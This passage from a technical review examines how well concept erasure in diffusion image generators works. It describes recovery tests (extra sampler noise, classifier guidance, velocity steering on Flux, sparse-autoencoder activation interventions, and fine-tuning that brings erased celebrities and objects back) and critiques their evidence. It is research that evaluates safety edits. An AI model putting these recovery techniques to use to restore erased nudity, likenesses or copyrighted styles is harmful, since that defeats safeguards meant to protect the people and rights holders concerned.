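$$z_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{\big|b_{t-1}^2 - m\,\sigma_t^2\big|}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) + m\,\sigma_t\,\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of it that a standard random sampler adds. With $m=0$ the sampler is deterministic, and with $m=1$ it adds the usual noise. The test uses larger values. If we treat the predicted and fresh noise as independent, and the quantity inside the bars is positive, the total noise after the step has variance

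$$b_{t-1}^2 + m(m-1)\,\sigma_t^2.$$

For $m>1$ this exceeds $b_{t-1}^2$, the level that the network expects, so the model has to redraw more of the picture than usual.

According to Lu and colleagues, an edit may only steer the model's usual path away from the concept. Random noise can push the latent off that path into a region where the model still responds to the concept, and later steps then complete the image. In one example, adding noise brought back a church with the same prompt and seed for which textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed. On average, it also succeeded more often than textual inversion against the task-vector edit and gradient ascent, although its success rate against gradient ascent was only 2.7 per cent.

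The test adds very little information about the concept, but its scoring is generous. Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures per prompt with different amounts of noise and used CLIP to choose the one that best matched the concept. Choosing one picture out of 24 conveys at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, far too little to describe a parachute, but it makes rare successes common. A model that draws the concept in 1 per cent of its pictures will draw it at least once in 21 per cent of batches of 24, close to UCE's score of 21.9 per cent. In the workshop paper, Lu and colleagues kept the picture with the highest CLIP score out of five and then reported that same score, which raises the result even if the noise has no effect.

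Standard samplers that add noise are a better comparison than a deterministic sampler, which produces the target concept close to 0 per cent of the time. In the preprint's appendix, DDIM with the usual amount of noise produces it in 18.3 per cent of pictures for UCE, 20.6 per cent for ESD-x and 13.8 per cent for ESD-u, and another common sampler that adds noise gives similar rates. The extra noise therefore adds only 4 points for UCE, 10 for ESD-x and 14 for ESD-u. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best of 24, because the preprint describes this selection only for the noise test.

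This makes the noise test less impressive as an attack but its finding more worrying, because a user can recover some of these erased concepts just by choosing an ordinary sampler. Researchers who check an edit with a deterministic sampler may also overestimate how well it works.

### Steering with a classifier

Lu and colleagues also turned the older technique of guiding generation with a separate classifier into a recovery test. They trained a small classifier to estimate the probability $f(z_t,t)$ that a noisy latent contains the erased concept. During generation, they moved the latent in the direction that raises this probability:

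$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + s\,\lambda_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log f(z_t,t),$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the push and $\lambda_t$ scales it with the current noise level.

The classifier's gradient acts as a new prompt term in the earlier split of the score. It should restore the concept if the model has learned to avoid it, and achieve less if the concept has been destroyed, so classifier guidance is the most direct of these tests for telling avoidance from destruction.

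According to Paper Notes' summary of Lu and colleagues' conference paper, guidance and extra noise together bring UCE to 75.6 per cent and ESD-x to 73.3, almost as high as the unedited model. The UCE result agrees with the earlier algebraic argument. The task-vector edit reaches 30.2 per cent with the classifier alone, about five times its rate under textual inversion, so its low score under textual inversion doesn't show that the model had lost the concept.

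The classifier contains information about what the concept looks like and can change all 16,384 numbers in the latent at every step, so in principle it could supply much of the picture. Gradient ascent is again a partial control. Under the same kind of guidance, a model erased this way produces the concept in only 3.7 per cent of pictures, so the classifier can't make every model produce it. But gradient ascent trains a model to avoid the concept, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from a model that was never trained on it. Applying the guidance to such a model would show how much of the picture comes from the classifier.

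This test computes gradients only through the small classifier, and the visual and noise tests don't use the erased model's gradients either. For several edits, a searcher can therefore recover the concept by running the model and controlling its latents, without the gradient access assumed in the general argument for recoverability.

### What appears in place of the concept

Lu and colleagues also looked at what a model generates in place of the erased concept as the edit grows stronger. At each strength, they generated 25 images from the concept's name and measured how far their average CLIP embedding had moved from the original model's.

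With gradient ascent and the task-vector edit, the average moves steadily away as the edit gets stronger, and the pictures tend to settle on one replacement, which Lu and colleagues call a "memory sink" in the workshop paper. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the average soon stops moving much, and the pictures are more varied. Lu and colleagues explain this difference by two kinds of erasure. In the first, the word has lost its effect, so the model draws roughly what it would draw without a prompt, and a stronger edit changes little. In the second, the word still guides the model towards the concept, but the concept has become unlikely, so the model draws something similar instead.

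They checked whether the replacements were new by applying textual inversion to the erased model's pictures of a replacement, to find an embedding for it in the original model. With that embedding, the original model could produce the replacement consistently, which suggests that the edit had redirected the model to a concept it had already learned. Here too, though, the learned embedding may only describe the replacement.

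Tracing is weaker evidence about removal than the recovery tests. It measures only how the model responds to the concept's name, so it can't show how likely the model is to generate the concept without a prompt. Some edits also use a replacement set in advance. Ablating Concepts, for example, replaces objects with a kangaroo, which appears consistently however much information about the object remains in the model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can produce consistent replacements too.

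### Resistance and collateral damage

The three edits that best resist a learned embedding do the most harm to other concepts (last row of the table), and Lu and colleagues conclude that robustness involves a trade-off. For each edit, they used the 12 concepts it wasn't meant to erase as controls and generated ten pictures of each. In their examples, erasing Van Gogh with STEREO or gradient ascent also spoiled pictures of churches and pictures in Picasso's style.

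Seven edits are too few to establish a fixed trade-off between preserving other concepts and resisting recovery. ESD-u preserves other concepts about as well as RECE does (70.4 against 71.7 per cent), yet a learned embedding recovers the concept it erased only about half as often. A developer who chose ESD-u over RECE would therefore get better resistance to this search with little extra damage to other concepts.

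General damage to the model's ability to draw can't fully explain why gradient ascent passes the tests. The edited model produces recognisable pictures of other concepts about two thirds as often as the original does. If recovery had fallen by the same proportion, textual inversion would have succeeded in roughly half of the pictures instead of 0.6 per cent. Most of the loss must be specific to the target concept or to the way the test searches for it.

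Textual inversion may have recovered little partly because gradient ascent raises the same error that textual inversion tries to lower. The embedding it found matched the concept less well than the plain name did, with a CLIP score of 22.7 compared with 24.3. The tests with extra noise and the classifier don't rely on that error and also recovered little, so the case for gradient ascent is stronger than it would be with the inversion result alone.

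Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without removing it. The results support this well for UCE and ESD-x, since several very different tests can recover concepts erased with either method. The results are less clear for the task-vector edit and STEREO, whose apparent success depends on the test. Gradient ascent seems to destroy the concept itself, but it also damages other concepts.

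### Steering newer models

All of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (*Revoking Amnesia*, 2025) studied Flux, a newer family of image generators that uses a transformer. Flux predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a latent should move from noise to a picture, rather than the noise in the latent. They report that erasure methods designed for Stable Diffusion work much less well on Flux.

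Gao and colleagues gave the original model and models edited to erase nudity the same prompt and seed, then compared the velocities they predicted at three timesteps. ESD had turned the velocity by about 32, 35 and 59 degrees, and Ablating Concepts by about 9, 13 and 32 degrees (calculated from the paper's cosine similarities). Gao and colleagues infer that erasure reroutes generation without removing information. The measurement doesn't show that the information remains, because a model that had truly lost the concept would also predict a different velocity when given its name.

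Their recovery test, RevAm, tries to correct the path during sampling and leaves the erased model's weights unchanged. At each step a small controller chooses two numbers, a scale $\rho$ and an angle $\phi$, and replaces the predicted velocity $v$ with

$$v' = \rho\,\|v\|\,\big(\cos\phi\;u + \sin\phi\;w\big).$$

Here $u$ is the direction of $v$. The second direction, $w$, comes from the difference between the erased model's velocities with and without the prompt, after subtracting its component along $v$. The controller learns by reinforcement learning. It generates a group of images, which detectors and a vision-language model score. An update then makes the choices that led to higher-scoring images more likely.

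This could work against an edit like ESD because of the direction $w$. After negative guidance, the prompt still changes the velocity roughly along the line between the concept and everything else, so pushing the velocity the opposite way along that line moves it back towards the concept. An edit that made the name meaningless would leave no such direction to reverse. This is an inference from the formula, and Gao and colleagues don't test it separately.

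The scoring models can recognize the concept, so RevAm also brings in outside knowledge, but little of it can affect the picture. The controller sets two numbers at each of 28 steps, or 56 in total, whereas the classifier in Lu and colleagues' test can change thousands of numbers at every step. The controller's largest allowed turn is also smaller than any angle measured for ESD. If such small corrections reliably bring a concept back, the erased model probably supplies most of what appears.

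Gao and colleagues report that RevAm had the highest success rate of the tests they compared, which included Prompting4Debugging, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, and took about a tenth as long as UnlearnDiffAtk. The erased models included one edited with EA, a method made for Flux's kind of architecture. But RevAm can make a few dozen pictures for each prompt while it learns, and some of these might show the concept by luck. A fair comparison would use the same number of pictures from the same erased model without steering, scored by the same detectors. This matters more on Flux than on Stable Diffusion, because when an edit works poorly to begin with, more of the unsteered pictures will show the concept.

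The ranking of edits by collateral damage doesn't hold on Flux either. Gao and colleagues left out UCE, the least harmful edit on Stable Diffusion 1.4, because it badly distorted images on Flux.

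## Tests that change the model's internal activations

Someone with an erased model's weights can also change its activations while it runs. In the toy example, this would bring back even a concept that no embedding could reach. This is harder in a real model because its layers pass on hundreds or thousands of numbers for each location in the image, and the tester has to know which ones to change. SAE-Audit, a recovery test by Shi and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder to identify them.

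### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the standard form. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

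The first formula encodes the activation as a list $z$ of feature values, and ReLU sets any negative value to zero. The second decodes the list. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, so $\hat x$ is a constant plus each active feature's direction multiplied by its value. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second pushes most of the values to zero. A later variant, TopK, drops the second term and simply keeps the $K$ largest values. For the same number of active features it reconstructs activations more accurately.

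The autoencoder is trained without labels for its features, so a feature may respond to cats, to fur, or to nothing that has a name. SAE-Audit uses TopK autoencoders that describe each location with at most 32 features out of as many as 5,120. On new pictures from the original model, these features account for only about half of the variation in the activations, so the test has to preserve the rest.

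### How SAE-Audit works

The test covers one concept and one erasure method at a time and needs both the original and the erased model. Shi and colleagues wrote 20 pairs of prompts for each concept. The prompts in each pair describe the same scene, but one has a cat, for example, and the other has a dog. With ten random seeds for each pair, this gives 200 cases. A case counts only if the original model draws a cat from the cat prompt but not from the dog prompt, and the erased model doesn't draw a cat from the cat prompt. The prompts cover five kinds of scene. Three are used to find the features, one to set the strength of the intervention, and one for the final test. The final test therefore uses new scenes but the same seeds.

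Next, Shi and colleagues chose where to intervene. For each of the 38 suitable blocks of layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they measured how much the original model's activations change when a cat replaces the dog. They ranked the blocks by two rules. The consistency rule divides the average change by how much the change varies between cases, and the size rule divides the average change by the size of the activations for the dog prompt. They selected three blocks with each rule and ran the whole test once for each set.

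At each selected block, an autoencoder learns from the original model's activations only, then encodes the activations of both models. Let $\mu_i^N$ be the average difference in feature $i$ between cat and dog prompts in the original model, and $\mu_i^E$ the same difference in the erased model. The score for a feature is

$$V_i = A_i\,(1 - R_i),$$

where $A_i$ is the size of $\mu_i^N$ relative to its variation between cases, and $R_i$ is the share of the response that survives erasure (the ratio $\mu_i^E/\mu_i^N$, limited to between 0 and 1). A high score means that the feature responded reliably to cats before the edit and responds much less after it. The test keeps the ten best features at each block, 30 in all.

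These features define a fixed direction. The list $\pi$ contains $\mu_i^N$ for each chosen feature and zero for the others. While the erased model runs, the test encodes its activation $h$, adds $\alpha\pi$ to the feature values, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Since decoding is linear apart from a constant, everything cancels except the addition:

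$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma \odot (W_{\text{dec}}\,\pi),$$

where $\sigma$ restores the original scale of each channel. The autoencoder's errors disappear from the sum, and only the direction it found remains. The model receives the same addition at every location in the image, at all 50 steps and for every test prompt. The tester tries strengths $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 32 on the validation scenes and keeps the best. None of this requires gradients through the diffusion model.

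As a control, Shi and colleagues shuffled the same values onto other features and added those at the same strength. They counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features gave significantly higher detector scores than the control features and the share of test pictures showing the concept was at least 20 percentage points higher.

### What came back

Shi and colleagues tried six erasure methods (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, and two from 2026, SPEED and SDErasure) on 13 concepts. In the versions tested, all except ESD-u change only cross-attention weights. Of the 78 concept-method pairs, 67 had enough usable cases. The other 11 did not, mostly because the erased model still generated the concept from ordinary prompts, so the results don't cover the least successful erasures.

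Of the 67 pairs, 40 met the criterion for recovery under at least one of the two rules. These included 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. Under the size rule, 37 pairs met the criterion, and under the consistency rule, 22 did. The lower four rows of the table give average detection rates under the size rule.

| | Objects (23 pairs) | Nudity (5) | Styles (19) | Copyright (20) |
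|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered under either rule | 21 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Chosen features | 68% | 66% | 24% | 17% |
| Average difference, no autoencoder | 20% | 18% | 37% | 4% |
| Direction for a different concept | 4% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Random features | 4% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

All five recovered styles are Georges Seurat's, each recovered under a different erasure method. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's labels, the share of pictures it assigned to Seurat fell from 94 to 19 per cent for ESD-x, but only from 88 to 75 per cent for the original model. The intervention had mostly restored a generic pointillist look rather than Seurat's own style.

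Some of the recovered objects are also doubtful. Under the size rule, the detector found a bicycle in every test picture for all five methods, but only 1 per cent of those pictures still showed the person the prompt asked for, because bicycle frames had filled the image. Other interventions produced cat fur but no cat. Of the 40 recovered pairs, 31 kept enough of the scene by a measure based on CLIP similarity.

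The low rates for styles don't mean that the edits removed them. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, without an autoencoder, met the 20-point margin for 9 of the 14 pairs involving Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, while the chosen features recovered none. For Van Gogh under ESD-x, replacing the whole activation at three blocks with the original model's had no effect, but a learned embedding brought the style back in every test picture. An intervention may therefore fail only because the tester chose the wrong blocks.

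### Why the authors call the results exploratory

Shi and colleagues describe the main results as exploratory because they had seen some test results before they finished designing the test. Pilot test results influenced how they calculated the direction. They ran most of the size-rule tests after seeing how the consistency rule performed on the same scenes, and the figure of 40 is based on the better outcome for each pair. They also changed the eligibility rule for Kirchner's style after the original rule left too few usable cases, and settled on a measure of scene preservation after looking at 11 sets of results.

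They therefore ran a fresh test on cats erased with UCE, rebuilding the models from public weights and fixing every setting before generating the test pictures. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and in none with random ones. This difference of 14.6 percentage points was below the margin they had required for recovery, although cats erased with UCE had reached 76 per cent in the main results. The fresh test was harder because it included cases where the original model also failed, and the detector found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 pictures. Even allowing for this, the intervention produced cats only a third as often as the original model did.

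The results were more favourable when people judged the pictures. They recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the intervention, 2 of 20 with random features and 18 of 20 from the original model. In 10 of the 12, the rest of the scene also matched the prompt. The detector's strict cutoff probably misses many recognisable cats, but 20 pictures of one concept are too few to validate all the results in the table.

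The fresh test also casts doubt on how SAE-Audit selects features. In a comparison on the same 48 cases, features chosen by the scoring rule of SAeUron, an erasure method built on sparse autoencoders, produced cats in 21 pictures, while those chosen by SAE-Audit's own rule produced cats in 8. SAeUron's rule selects features that respond more to the concept than to other things, whether or not the edit weakened them. The weakened features are therefore not necessarily the ones that matter most for recovery.

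The one trial on Flux had a still weaker result. The Double Projections method had erased English springer spaniels from the model. The detector found the breed in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones, compared with 6 for the erased model without intervention and 26 for the original. Random features also accounted for more than half of the rise in the detector's average score, so disturbing the model in any direction produced much of the effect.

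### Did the concept survive, or did the direction supply it?

A recovery in SAE-Audit has two main explanations. The erased model may have kept everything it needs to draw a cat and lost only the signal that triggers drawing one, so restoring that signal is enough. Or the direction, which comes from a model that can draw cats, may supply enough of a cat's appearance for the erased model to fill in the rest from its general knowledge of animals.

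The controls in the table show that the direction has to be specific to the concept, but both explanations predict that. A further control used features whose response to the concept had survived the edit. Under the consistency rule, these produced the concept in 4 per cent of pictures on average, compared with 22 per cent for features whose response the edit had weakened. This difference fits the idea that the edit cut off a signal and the test restored it, but it also fits the idea that the weakened features describe the concept better.

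Tests are more informative when the prompt leaves out the erased concept. Shi and colleagues added an early version of the cat direction to the activations of an ESD-x model with cats erased while it was generating images of dogs or trucks.

| Prompt and intervention | Cat detected | Prompted object still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, none | 2 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Dog, random features | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
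| Dog, cat direction | 29 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Truck, none | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Truck, random features | 0 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Truck, cat direction | 5 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Adding the direction can evidently produce a cat without the word "cat" in the prompt, so it does more than restore the effect of a blocked word. This looks easier than it is with dog prompts, because the direction is the average difference between cats and dogs, and adding it to a dog should give something close to a cat. With truck prompts, which had no part in defining the direction, cats appeared in only one picture in eight.

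A direction can prompt a model to draw a cat without itself containing the information needed to draw one. *SHIFT* (2026) describes directions that add objects or styles to a generator's pictures without changing its weights, and the generator presumably supplies that information. SAE-Audit's direction has at most 3,840 numbers across the three blocks, about five times as many as a learned embedding and a quarter as many as a latent. It's also the same at every location, so it can't specify where the ears go in relation to the eyes, and the erased model has to supply that arrangement. But a model that can draw dogs already has a suitable arrangement, and the pictures of fur without a cat suggest that the direction sometimes supplies little more than a texture.

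The results for different edits give some evidence that the concepts survived the edits. For objects and nudity, all 23 pairs recovered when the edit had changed only cross-attention, but only three of five recovered with ESD-u, which changes the layers that would have to respond to the direction. If the direction supplied nearly everything needed for recovery, the choice of edited layers should matter less. However, five pairs is a small sample, and ESD-u may have made those layers respond differently to any intervention.

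The strengths used are evidence against the idea that the later layers only need their old signal back, because we would then expect a strength near 1 to be enough. In an earlier set of 72 runs, 31 used the highest strength available, which adds 32 times the average difference measured in the original model. Part of the gap arises because the averages include background areas where the concept never appears, and the 30 features capture only part of the signal. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that steering with such features can produce abnormal activations and visible flaws. Shi and colleagues found few individual values outside their normal range, but values that are each normal can still form an abnormal combination.

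In an early version of the test on cats and UCE, Shi and colleagues passed the erased model's activations through the autoencoder and back without adding anything. Cats returned in 16 to 34 per cent of pictures, depending on the autoencoder, which is harder to attribute to an injected direction. Some trace of the concept may have survived in the activations, and the reconstruction may have removed whatever was masking it. But these autoencoders had learned from the original model's pictures of cats and dogs, so they could also have pulled an ambiguous activation towards a cat.

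A direction might also affect the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, the second is zero for every input but is strongly connected to the output, and the third normally determines the output. Copying values from another input along the sum of the first two units' directions moves the second unit off zero, which changes the output as if the third had changed. One check is to replace the layer's whole activation instead. In an example from the 2023 paper, revisited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), intervening along a misleading direction lowered the measured output by 46.7 per cent, while replacing the whole activation changed it by only 8 per cent.

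Shi and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on five pairs. When they replaced whole activations with those from the original model, cats reappeared in 89 per cent of pictures for ESD-x and 92 per cent for UCE. Using the direction alone brought cats back in 53 and 76 per cent. These results therefore don't show the warning pattern, in which a direction outperforms the activation it comes from. However, the comparison doesn't measure how much of the cat concept the erased model kept, because the whole activation supplies even more information than the direction.

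Shi and colleagues conclude that the amount of information left after erasure "remains unresolved", and that their test measures how the erased model responds to a direction taken from the original model. To check whether recovered cats come mainly from information left in the erased model or from the added direction, a tester could add the same direction to a model trained on everything except cats. If that model produced cats about as often as the erased model, the direction would be supplying most of what the test recovers.

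### Restoration in image classifiers

A similar test on image classifiers includes a control of roughly this kind. Researchers on machine unlearning try to make a trained classifier forget one class of images but still recognise the others. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on a vision transformer that had learned general features from a large image collection and then learned to sort pictures into ten classes. The class to forget was birds in one data set and gas pumps in another.

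They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that best identified the class. They then gave the same picture to the original and the unlearned model, and changed each chosen feature $j$ in the unlearned one to

$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,\big(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}}\big), \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80 per cent at one or more of the three layers tested, in both data sets. Jang and colleagues concluded that most methods only suppress a class.

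The test supplies a lot of information because it copies the original model's response to the same picture that the classifier has to label, whereas SAE-Audit adds one fixed direction to every picture. The copied response comes from a late layer, where the original model has nearly finished computing the answer. The formula also overshoots, since $\alpha = 1$ would restore the original value and $\alpha = 10$ goes ten times as far.

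The control model started again from the general features learned in the first stage of training, then learned every class except the forgotten one, birds. Before the intervention it never identified a bird correctly, and afterwards it did so up to 99.6 per cent of the time. Jang and colleagues infer that the general features survived, which is probably right, since a large image collection will contain birds. But surviving features don't explain how the model matched birds to the correct one of its ten labels, if its output layer was new and had been trained only on the other nine. Perhaps the injected values made those nine so unlikely that only the bird label was left. Whatever the reason, the control scores as high as most of the unlearned models, so a high score can't show that an unlearning method failed.

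Low scores are also hard to interpret. A method called EU-K, which resets some layers and retrains them, scored zero throughout, and Jang and colleagues count this as deletion. But if the reset layers come after the point of intervention, there is no reason to expect them to work with the original model's features, even if the earlier layers still recognise birds perfectly. The intervention itself can also do damage, as with another method, Bad-T, where it lowered accuracy on birds from 9.5 per cent to below 1.

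Unlearned image classifiers can be tested more simply, without injecting anything, by training a small linear classifier, or probe, on the model's features. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), probes recognised the forgotten class 70 to 83 per cent of the time for four unlearning methods, although the unlearned models themselves almost never did. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports the same pattern and traces it to methods that mainly alter the final layer. A successful probe shows that the features still distinguish the class, but not that the rest of the model can use them.

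Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, address that gap by amplifying a signal already present in the model's features. They study a different problem, classifiers that rely on misleading cues such as the background behind a bird. Their test finds the direction in which a model's features vary with the cue, triples each picture's own component along it, and classifies the result with the model's original output layer. A probe could still detect the cue in nearly all the models they examined. Amplification had little effect on some of these models, which suggests that their output layers no longer used the cue, but it made others rely on the cue again.

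The same approach could work for image generators. A tester would amplify whatever difference between cats and dogs remains in the erased model, rather than importing it from the original. UCE leaves some of this difference in place. When both models received identical inputs, the features that Shi and colleagues chose kept a median of 3 to 13 per cent of their response to cats, depending on the block. If amplification brought cats back, they could not have come from the original model. A failure would not show that the erased model had lost the ability to draw cats, because its later layers might still be able to do so if the signal reached them.

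## Tests that train the erased model further

Unlike the tests described so far, further training changes the erased model's weights. The results are harder to interpret because training can add a concept to a model as well as bring back one that was there. The interpretation depends mostly on the training pictures. If they show the target concept, the tester has supplied it. If they don't, the model either still had the concept or built something similar from related things in the pictures.

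### Training on pictures of something else

People often fine-tune published models to add a style or a product, and most have no interest in the erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this ordinary training can undo an erasure. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 in four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned each erased model on randomly chosen concepts from the same domain, such as other celebrities in the celebrity task, leaving out the erased ones, and prompted it for the erased concepts. They call a concept's return after such training "concept resurgence".

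The table gives the percentage of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which an automatic judge found the erased content, before and after the extra training. SDD trains the model to respond to the concept's name as if the prompt were empty.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
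| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are some of the best evidence in this literature that an erased concept can survive. A model can't learn what Andrew Garfield looks like by training on other actors, and it received no picture of him, no classifier's gradient and none of the original model's activations. So when ESD's recognition rate rises from 14.4 to 95.0 per cent, the faces almost certainly come from the erased model's own weights.

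The object results are weaker evidence. The objects come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of ten categories, and the seven that remained include trucks and airplanes. Further training on trucks may make a model better at drawing cars even if it has kept little that is specific to cars. Some of the other figures hardly concern resurgence, because the first edit hadn't worked. SalUn's models still drew the erased objects in 83.1 per cent of pictures before any further training, with large differences between runs. UCE's small change on unsafe content has the same problem, since its rate started at 64.9 per cent. Suriyakumar and colleagues report modest resurgence for MACE on all four tasks, but its rate on objects fell slightly.

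Very little training can bring erased concepts back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, they began to return after 20 training steps with 250 pictures. Erasing more concepts together sharply increased resurgence with ESD but made no noticeable difference with the other six methods.

Testing only with prompts for the erased concept can miss its return. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found erased objects in images generated from other prompts, such as a car in response to a prompt for an airplane. This happened in at least one of the object tasks with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE, but not with the other three methods. UCE looks almost perfectly stable in the table, but the table doesn't measure this kind of failure.

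An edit may also damage the model in general, in which case further training could repair it and restore the erased concept along with everything else. A study of language models, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, shows how to check for this. Training on school mathematics problems raised scores on a test of the erased hazardous knowledge for five of six unlearning methods. For one method, GradDiff, scores on a test of general knowledge rose too, so its recovery may have been only a general repair. The equivalent check for image models is whether they improve as much at drawing unrelated concepts as at drawing the erased one. Suriyakumar and colleagues reduced the problem by focusing on erased models that still drew other things well.

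### Training on near and distant neighbours

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, studied the same effect with closer control over the training pictures. For each target, they asked a language model for ten related concepts, from close to distant. For the golf ball, these ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures of each concept with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that showed the target. They then trained the erased model on one concept after another, going through each set eight times.

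The figures below, from the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, are the percentages of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept before and after all ten rounds.

| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Van Gogh | Brad Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98 | 100 | 98 | 68 |
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 18 → 100 | 8 → 44 | 3 → 54 |
| SalUn | 0 → 46 | – | 15 → 70 | – |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 28 → 49 | – | 4 → 33 |
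| UCE | 1 → 11 | 0 → 5 | 31 → 53 | 4 → 24 |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 22 | 0 → 13 | – |
| Ablating Concepts | 63 → 96 | – | 96 → 94 | – |

In this study too, further training reverses ESD's erasures, while UCE's erasures of objects are much more resistant. But UCE looks less stable than it did in the earlier study. After UCE had erased Brad Pitt, further training brought him back in 24 per cent of pictures, about a third of the unedited model's rate.

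The Van Gogh column is hard to trust. The training concepts included Impressionism, Expressionism and Neo-Impressionism, which have much in common with his painting. Most of the test prompts also describe his pictures, with swirling skies, sunflowers and wheat fields, so an image could be classified as a Van Gogh partly because the model followed the description. The golf ball results are less affected by these problems, although one of the prompts mentions dimples.

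George and colleagues also counted how many concepts they had to train on before the target revived, which they defined as a classifier accuracy of 30 per cent and a CLIP score within 0.02 of the original model's. With ESD, the erased concept "golf ball" revived after four. The supplement describes the training order both as least similar to the target first and as most similar first, so the count can't show whether training on distant concepts is enough. Revival after four concepts would be much less surprising if training began with golf clubs and tees than if it began with yoga mats and piano keyboards.

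### The linear theory of resurgence

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to explain resurgence with a model simple enough for proofs. It predicts noise by applying a single matrix to the noisy latent, $W z_t$, and training minimises $\mathbb{E}\|W z_t - \epsilon\|^2$. They represent the erased concept as a subspace $\mathcal{C}$, a set of directions in latent space. They define erasure as $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, where $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ projects onto $\mathcal{C}$, which means that the prediction $W z_t$ has no component in those directions. The gradients from the new pictures span another subspace, $\mathcal{S}$.

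In the notation used earlier for the noisy latent, with $a_t$ as the share of picture and $b_t$ as the share of noise, their two bounds are

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W L\| \ge 2 b_t\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \|P_{\mathcal{C}}\,\Delta W\| \ge \frac{2 b_t\sqrt{\gamma}}{a_t^2\lambda_{\max} + b_t^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the new pictures within the erased directions. According to the first bound, overlap gives the training gradient a component in the erased subspace. The second bound concerns the size of the resulting weight change. Its denominator reflects the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is low, the minimum is far away, so even a small gradient can lead to a large change. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some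 resurgence is inevitable whenever the two subspaces overlap at all.

The bounds don't support that conclusion. Suriyakumar and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the *smallest* overlap, so it is zero if any direction in $\mathcal{S}$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal{C}$. Both bounds then guarantee only that a length is at least zero, which is true of any length.

Looking at a single erased direction reveals a bigger problem. Let $w$ be the weight along it and $\lambda$ the variance of the new pictures along it. If the pictures average zero there, the loss is

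$$L(w) = w^2\,(a_t^2\lambda + b_t^2) - 2 b_t w + 1.$$

At $w = 0$ the slope is $-2b_t$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The gradient comes from the added noise, which fills every direction, so it is there even when the new pictures have nothing in common with the concept. If $\lambda = 0$, training ends at $w = 1/b_t$. Putting that into the formula for the estimated clean latent gives

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - b_t w z_t}{a_t} = 0,$$

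so the model has learned to clear the direction completely, which is the opposite of drawing the concept. With $w = 0$, the supposedly erased state, the model removes no noise there and passes everything through. A weight that moves away from zero in this theory is therefore no sign that a concept has returned.

Curvature determines how far the weights move if training runs to the minimum. But a short fine-tuning run changes each weight in proportion to the slope, and low curvature doesn't make those first steps any larger. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the linear case and may not extend to real networks.

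### Why UCE stays stable

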